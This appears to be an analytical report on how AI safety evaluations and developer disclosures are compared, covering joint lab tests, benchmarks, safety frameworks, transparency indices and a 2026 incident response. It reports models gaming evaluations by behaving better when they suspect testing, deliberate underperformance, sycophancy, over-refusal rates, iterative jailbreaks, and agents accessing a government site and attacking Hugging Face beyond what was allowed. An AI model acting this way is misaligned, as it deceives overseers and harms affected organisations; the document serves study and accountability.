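Anthropic used an AI agent to hold long simulated conversations with models, about 1,000 with 32 turns and another 250 with 80. A Claude model then scored the answers without being told which model had written them. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with harmful requests. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they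 wanted to hear.

In the two reports, OpenAI and Anthropic reach opposite conclusions about whose models refuse more. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for factual errors, far more than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both findings can be right because OpenAI asked difficult factual questions without letting the models look anything up, while Anthropic put models in extreme situations, such as controlling much of a company's infrastructure.

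OpenAI's factual tests also show why it is hard to rank a cautious model against a bold one. Claude avoided many false statements by refusing to answer, but its accuracy was still low when it did answer. Suppose one model of each kind is given 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 10 |
| Correct | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong | 18 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 50% |
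| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 60% | 56% |

The cautious model makes far fewer errors in total but is slightly less reliable when it does answer. A hospital might still prefer it, since a nurse who gets no answer can ask a colleague. A developer could make either model look better by publishing only one of the last two rows.

Both companies warned against using the exercise as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knew its own models better. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from earlier attacks on its own models, so they targeted weaknesses Claude might not share. OpenAI's automated grader also made mistakes. After OpenAI accounted for them in one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3.

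Bowman and colleagues said their absolute scores were not meaningful, because the scores depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. They ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, whereas o3 is built to reason before it answers. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with their testing tools.

The exercise was better at finding problems than at ranking companies. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its praise is more believable than OpenAI's own would be. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but it is unclear whether they have run a second round. The larger reviews of 2026 relied on outside evaluators such as METR rather than competitors.

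### Why the same test can still mislead

The joint exercise would have been easier to interpret if both companies had used the same tests, but using the same tests doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

**Settings and safeguards.** Mistral's models moved up a grade when MLCommons added a filter, so comparing one company's bare model with another's finished product would partly measure the filter. A model's own settings also affect results. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude did better with its extended reasoning switched off. MLCommons requires any developer that advertises a grade to sell the system with the same instructions, weights and safety features it had in the test, and can permanently ban one that does not.

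**Training on the test.** Models learn from vast amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. A model that has memorized the right refusals to a public safety test will look safer than a rival that has not seen the test, even if the two behave identically with real users.

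A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score on OpenAI's test of whether a model would reveal a secret password. Those scores don't show which of the three would fail a harder test. Developers may keep citing a saturated test because it makes their models look good.

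AILuminate scores one answer to one prompt, but a determined attacker will keep trying. Cisco (2026) criticizes AILuminate, HarmBench and similar benchmarks for understating the risk from repeated attempts, though Cisco sells AI security products and benefits from such warnings. MLCommons' own evidence supports this criticism. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, PRISM Eval rewrote prompts in response to a model's answers and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so a fixed list of attacks could favor a model that happens to resist those particular attacks.

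**Evaluation awareness.** A model may also behave better in a test because it recognizes the test. Suppose model A would break the rules 5% of the time in real use, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will break the rules in 1% of tests. Model B would break the rules 3% of the time in real use and never recognizes a test, so it will break them in 3% of tests. Model B will look three times as dangerous as model A, although it is safer. Testing with more prompts would not correct the ranking, but it would make readers more confident in it.

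Developers have had evidence of this effect since at least 2025. That September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of one set of test conversations, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. That month, OpenAI and Apollo Research also reported that OpenAI's reasoning models took fewer forbidden actions in secret when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated.

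Tests of ability have a related weakness, because testers may not notice if a model underperforms on purpose. In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere described a contest in which one team trained some models to do this and a second team could not reliably identify them. The contest does not show that commercial models underperform on purpose, since the first team trained the behavior in.

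Evaluation awareness probably distorts AILuminate less than it distorts tests of AI agents. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb will usually refuse whether or not it suspects a test. But an agent that finds a chance to cheat may act differently if it believes nobody is watching, and Gray Swan's tracker and the joint exercise found some of the largest differences between models in such cases.

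### Public rules and hidden questions

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between open and secret benchmarks. A benchmark's maker would publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, but keep its content private, including the questions and answer key. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, but keeps the questions on current tests secret.

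Hiding the content is meant to discourage developers from gaming the test. If a developer knows only that the test will draw 1,000 prompts about self-harm from a large pool, the surest way to score well is to make the model handle self-harm well. Truong and colleagues cite several economic models in which some secrecy or randomness in a test discourages gaming, though they acknowledge the results depend on the models' assumptions.

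Keeping test questions secret works less well for AI than for students. Students forget most of the SAT, but testing a model through its developer's online service sends every question to the developer's computers. After one official AILuminate run, the developer could in principle have all 12,000 prompts. MLCommons can then use its reserve prompts. If a system broke the rules on 1% of the old prompts but 4% of equally difficult new ones, the old ones had probably leaked.

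When benchmark questions are hidden, outsiders must also trust whoever wrote them. They cannot spot a badly worded prompt, or notice that the prompts resemble those a sponsor uses to train its own models. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that both runs private benchmarks and sells services to developers may be tempted to favor its customers. They propose publishing the design and inviting outside audits.

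AILuminate comes fairly close to the proposal, since its hazard definitions and grading formula are public and its official prompts are secret. Keeping the judge secret is harder to defend than keeping the prompts secret, because the judge's errors can change a grade. MLCommons could keep the judge secret and still publish how often the judge disagrees with human raters on each graded system. Readers could then see whether the judge grades one developer's style of answer more harshly than another's.

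The compromise seems better than either extreme for tests people use to choose between products. Fully public tests are still useful for research, where anyone who doubts a result should be able to see exactly which prompts caused it. A benchmark maker can serve both purposes by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

### What would settle the question

A body with no stake in the result could produce a ranking that buyers and officials could rely on by running the same hidden tests on the versions that customers use. The American government has tested face-recognition software in roughly this way for years. Several organizations now do part of this for AI.

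*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four developers under the same conditions. Two resisted every attempt, and the other two failed many times. These differences are large enough to be clear without detailed statistical analysis, and no reader could have learned of them from four separate system cards.

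Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also tests models privately for AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. Still, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result for hijacking, at 94.3%.

MLCommons has the most developed rules, but employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped build its AILuminate benchmark, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a program of official tests on private benchmarks, with a simple risk label for buyers. The program's backers include Google and Microsoft, whose models could receive the label.

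Governments have less to gain than developers do from a particular model scoring best. In October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI, the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 600 questions that models should not have seen before. Scale's Max Fenkell said that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. However, Scale, a private company, ran this benchmark itself, on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models got about 67% right, so the test is not yet saturated.

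A neutral tester could buy access to each product under an ordinary customer's name, which would make it hard for a developer to supply a special version. The tester could give every product the same number of attempts, include harmless requests to detect excessive caution, and repeat the test with new prompts after each major update. With 12,000 prompts per product, the test could distinguish a 2% violation rate from a 3% one if the prompts were varied enough and the judge treated every developer's answers alike.

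The tester could do all this without a developer's permission, unless the terms of service forbid it. The tester would still need the developer's help to test a closed model without its safeguards, or a model that only the developer's staff can use.

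## Do developers publish what they promised?

When outsiders cannot test a model themselves, they depend on what its developer publishes, and most large developers have promised to publish something. Anyone can easily check whether a company published a particular document by a particular date, but a general promise of transparency is almost impossible to break.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published one by about the end of 2025. Ten had made the Seoul promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are Magic and Nvidia. The six Seoul signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation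 Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

IBM and Samsung mostly build smaller models, so they could argue that commitments about frontier AI do not yet apply to them. Mistral and Z.ai would find that harder to argue. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies to publish a full framework. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline and replaced it with a finished version in August 2025.

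Signatories had also promised that their frameworks would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examined how far the twelve published frameworks did this. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

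Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The standard was demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry might naturally fall short of it. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. That score was 54%, so a company with the median score could have tripled it by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

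All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause at some level of danger can reach that level, continue development, and still have kept its word. Ten of the 16 signatories published a framework, but hardly any stated clearly what risk they would not tolerate.

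None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. So when Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought editorial control over evaluators in 2026, they broke no promise in those frameworks.

The scores cover what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions, although all but xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

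### System cards that came late

In July 2023 Google and OpenAI also promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

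Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations depended on which releases the promise covered, and the companies largely decided that themselves. A late model card is still useful to researchers, but by then customers are already using the model and anyone who wants to misuse it has had weeks to try.

### The first Hiroshima reports

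Companies that join the OECD's Hiroshima scheme promise only to answer questions. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to take part when it opened in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). By late November, 24 organizations had filed, but that total doesn't show whether all 13 were among them. Bogen and colleagues counted nine filers from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

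The organizations all answered the same 39 questions, in reports of 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of specific models, and one focused more on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other companies' systems. A reader comparing how two organizations test for dangerous capabilities might find a company policy in one report and a single product in the other.

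The questionnaire caused part of the problem, because many questions asked whether an organization did something without asking how. About a third of the reports also relied heavily on links to outside pages. If a company later changes a linked page, readers cannot tell what the original answer was. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail and pointed to documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to say more.

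Filers said they had benefited from reporting whether or not anyone read the reports. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several said that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. They also said it gave them a way to compare themselves with other companies. These are the participants' own impressions, but they are plausible, since a company that has to write down who can stop a release may discover that its staff don't know.

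Participants who objected to ranking the reports said it could penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part. That fear is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, where a company that expects a low rank can choose not to report. It would be less of a concern if companies had to report.

Only one more organization published a report under the scheme between November 2025 and May 2026. That brought the total to 25 as of May 4, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. Some organizations may have been waiting for the simpler questionnaire that the OECD was testing. When it launched that version in late May, the OECD (2026) said more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it. The number that filed by the September 1 cut-off is a better measure of the scheme's success.

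### Three attempts to score the industry

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of Stanford's index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the water they used in training. Five indicators cover risks and another five cover safeguards. A company gets the point for evaluating risks only if it tested the model before release and published the results at release, so a card published three weeks later should not count.

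The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to publish risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported the result as a fall, though it noted that the criteria had changed. The group of companies had changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index and scored poorly: xAI and Midjourney at 14, Alibaba at 26 and DeepSeek at 32. The other nine averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of about six points under stricter criteria, compared with the headline drop of 17.

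Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. New criteria probably don't explain all of this, since Amazon lost only two points. Companies also cooperated less. According to the index, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before.

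For the 2024 edition, the researchers requested reports from companies, which used them to publish facts they had never made public, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The rise that year shows that companies disclose more when asked, but not that they would have published those facts unasked.

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas of safety practice. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

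Companies scored higher on information sharing than overall, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But this area covers more than disclosure. One of its ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until certain conditions were met. A company that published all its test results could still lose credit for disagreeing with the statement.

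Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large developers, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organizations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers what companies publish after releasing a model. The nonprofit rated progress since 2025 on four practices: sharing information about how people use the models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users. It rated the leading organizations separately from the rest.

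The leaders had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. The rest had made only limited progress on incidents. For usage information, the page rates the rest as "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in another. Partnership on AI concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. System cards do not fill this gap, because they can show how often a model failed in tests but not how often it later helped someone commit a crime.

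### A count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, The Indian Express reported. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but not a published result that could be matched to the specific model.

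The definition was fairly broad. A result could be a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document that describes safety evaluations and attack testing in general terms but gives no results for any particular model.

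According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total comprised 741 product models and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a flagship with nine smaller versions and published thorough results only for the flagship, it would score 10%. Counting by model family would give it 100%. The rule is defensible because a smaller version may refuse dangerous requests less reliably than the flagship, but it makes a company that releases many sizes look worse than one that releases few. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies.

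SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, so they would probably do better. But Google and Meta have also released open-weight models in many sizes, so counting by the same rule could give a lower American figure than readers of system cards would expect. The Chinese figure also does not measure broken promises. Only one of the nine companies, Z.ai, was among the 16 that signed in Seoul, and China's binding rules mostly govern applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

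SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding depends much less on how SemiAnalysis counted sizes, but it would change if one of these companies published such tests for just one model.

### Why the scores disagree

The Stanford transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's index mostly agree on the eight companies that both score, although DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Meta on the Stanford index and much lower than Meta on the Institute's. IBM has the highest score ever recorded on the Stanford index, but METR's list includes no safety framework from IBM.

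| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, July 2026 (information sharing) | Safety Index, July 2026 (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns, using the institute's exact scores, is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. DeepSeek's rank changes the most. It publishes its models' weights and much about how it trains them, which earns it points in Stanford's index, but it publishes little about safety. The Future of Life Institute does not grade IBM, so IBM's missing grade is not a disagreement between the two indices.

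Partnership on AI rates the change in disclosure over a year, and it reports significant progress by the leaders on usage information. Wan and colleagues rate the level of disclosure, and they put usage data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Both can be right, because a company can publish more about usage than it did a year earlier and still disclose little.

A developer can therefore usually find a measure that favors it. The Stanford index is useful to a buyer who wants to know how a model was trained. Its overall score is of little use to someone worried about whether a developer would release a dangerous model, because only 10 of its 100 points concern risks and safeguards.

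### After California's law took effect

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so the Stanford scores of December 2025 are a useful baseline. If the researchers keep the same indicators in the next edition, they can compare the companies the law covers with those it does not.

For now, the best comparison across that date is between the Future of Life Institute's latest grades and those in its previous edition, from winter 2025. Of the five American companies, Meta rose from D to D+, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud stayed at D- while Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. These grades show no general improvement in safety practice among the American companies. They are much weaker evidence about disclosure, because most of the indicators concern other things, and the institute had added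 two new ones, on safety incidents and military use.

The institute noted that companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is better evidence that the law had some effect, although the European rules could have prompted the same changes. The new frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides.

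The law may also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to stop at a measured level of risk, a prosecutor can tell whether it did, but if it promises only "appropriate" measures, it can defend almost anything it did.

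In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB-53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the two sides read the relevant passage of the framework differently. The law still had some value because it forbids developers from lying about whether they follow their frameworks, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes. OpenAI's denial therefore carried a legal risk that an ordinary press statement would not.

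Some disclosures the law brought about, such as the risk summaries sent only to the state, will not appear in any public index. A company could therefore tell officials much more than it did in 2025 and get the same transparency score. Partnership on AI warns that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor this kind of private disclosure.

### Not tested or not published

In December 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with a system card that did not mention pre-release safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that outsiders could not know whether the company had done so. The SemiAnalysis count has the same limit, since the nine companies may have tested all 857 of their models or as few as 31.

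Some unpublished results certainly exist. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. But most of the results it has reported are anonymized, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers can know that it tested Alibaba's models without knowing which of them did badly.

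Testing a released model from outside does not settle whether its developer published what it promised. If a university group finds that a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer may have missed the problem or may have known about it and released the model anyway. The test result would be the same in both cases, although the second would be worse.

Test dates are more informative. If a card appears six weeks after launch, they show whether the developer ran the tests before launch and was slow to publish, or released the model untested. Developers could settle many such cases by printing the test date next to each result, which would give away nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

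Medicine deals with the same problem by registering studies in advance. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to register them publicly around the time they begin and to post the results later, so researchers can count the trials whose results never appeared. An AI developer could likewise register that it was about to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, without revealing the questions. If the entry still had no result a year later, the company would have either abandoned the test or withheld the result. The company could still run an unregistered test first to see how it would go, which is easier with software than with patients, so someone would need to inspect its records occasionally.

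A simpler rule would require developers to say, for each major risk, whether they tested for it and published the results, tested for it and withheld them, or did not test for it. The answers would reveal very little, and a false one could bring a penalty. Regulators could begin without creating any new duty to publish. The EU's AI Office already receives detailed reports on the most powerful models from companies that follow the European code. It could count the tests in those reports that are missing from the public summaries and publish the totals.

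## Do published results change what anyone does?

Supporters of disclosure hope that published safety results will lead developers to fix faults, governments to write rules, and customers to avoid the worst products. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a developer that fixes a fault after someone publishes it may have been about to fix it anyway.

### How developers respond to outside findings

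The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is a rare attempt to count responses to published results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in steps.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
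| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The other 154 significant findings (86%) had no such response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to publicly document the measure and credit the finding.

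This rule is strict enough to miss some real responses. If a university group published a phrasing that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer blocked it a week later without mentioning the group, publication would have worked, but the case would still count among the 154. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings. The count can also err in the other direction, since a company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, and their data can support little more than that.

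A count like this may miss some useful responses. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release. If the developer repairs a fault during that cycle, the public may never hear of it. Developers can also have reasonable grounds for not acting on a finding. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested.

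The study recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, finance and transport. In transport, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but after a crash it publishes them, tracks each recipient's reply, and labels the reply acceptable or unacceptable. A similar public list of AI findings would let readers see which developers had not answered, and it would cost very little.

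### Companies that an audit named

The best evidence that publication can change an AI product comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) all made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

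Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the same test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
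| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 points |

The named companies did better than Amazon and Kairos, but nobody had tested those two in 2017. They could have improved just as fast from a worse start, so the comparison doesn't prove that naming companies made the difference. The timing makes it likely, though. All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced theirs.

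IBM's case also shows why outsiders should run the second test. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a third test, run in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. It compared Microsoft and Amazon with Clarifai, which had not faced a public audit. The gap in guessing gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon, which the second audit had criticized by name, had fallen to 0.5. Amazon's improvement after that criticism strengthens the case for naming companies, although photographs of celebrities may be easier to classify than the portraits of members of parliament used in the earlier tests.

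But when the same products guessed people's ages, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the audited tasks. Age is harder to guess than gender, and Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, so the task may explain some of this. The warning still matters for AI safety, because a developer whose model does badly on a public test of bomb-making requests will probably work on those requests and may do nothing about a risk that has no public test.

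### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Casper and his co-authors also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Governments have reacted more strongly to real incidents, but it is harder to tell what disclosure added in those cases.

The clearest example began on June 18, 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation accessed non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI did not notice at the time. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI then reviewed its training incidents and learned of the Medicare access in August. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address.

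Hugging Face disclosed the July attack itself, so the news would have come out without a report from OpenAI. OpenAI had probably begun its review by the time METR and Redwood published their account of the attack on August 26, so the attack itself probably prompted the review, not the published account. Anthropic also searched its records after the attack. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic had to know about the attack to do this, but a short news item would have told it enough.

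The detailed accounts may have had more influence on the debate about outside review. NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators after several incidents. An outside investigation had just produced findings that the company had not published itself, which strengthened the case for such work. No one knows how much less the two companies would have promised if the public had known only about the attack.

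In Australia disclosure made a much bigger difference. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nobody in Australia knew of the breach before the email, so without it the prime minister would not have issued a public rebuke and the committee would have had nothing to ask about.

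Kwon apologized and said that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. He said the company had treated the matter as a technical one and had wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information. It was also checking its agents' testing back to November 2025, and an alarm now went off if a model in training used the internet in unintended ways. Information Age reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over US$500,000 a day on the review.

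These are large changes, though the evidence for most of them is OpenAI's own statements. The hearing probably didn't cause them. The week before it, OpenAI had already told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By then the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly criticized the company, and Kwon presumably knew he would have to appear before the committee, so the expectation of a hearing may have influenced OpenAI more than the questions did.

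On November 10 Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach and announced a new AI safety regulator. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes plans that would require companies to report incidents rapidly and accept independent evaluations of their models. None of this was law yet. The review asked officials to consider a reporting rule but did not specify the rule or a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

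Australia might have regulated AI developers without the breach. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI policy earlier in the year, and the committee was also hearing evidence on subjects such as copyright. The proposals closest to the Medicare case are easier to credit to OpenAI's disclosure, which came in a late email. They include deadlines for reporting incidents and a possible criminal offense for developers that don't take reasonable measures to stop a model from doing harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the government is also considering a duty to publish safety frameworks. If it becomes law, OpenAI's email will have led to much more disclosure.

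OpenAI's disclosure led to a public apology and a day of hostile questions, which a company that had kept quiet would probably have avoided. The Australian plans may partly correct this imbalance. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting. It has an obvious interest in such a rule, because its competitors would have the same duty.

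The government was less open about its own inquiry. It released the recommendations but not the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted, citing the Guardian. Other governments therefore can't learn much from Australia about how its agencies missed the intrusion.

### Customers and the public

There is little evidence on whether safety results affect what customers buy. No published study seems to compare purchases of AI models before and after a safety report came out, or between buyers who were shown a system card and buyers who were not.

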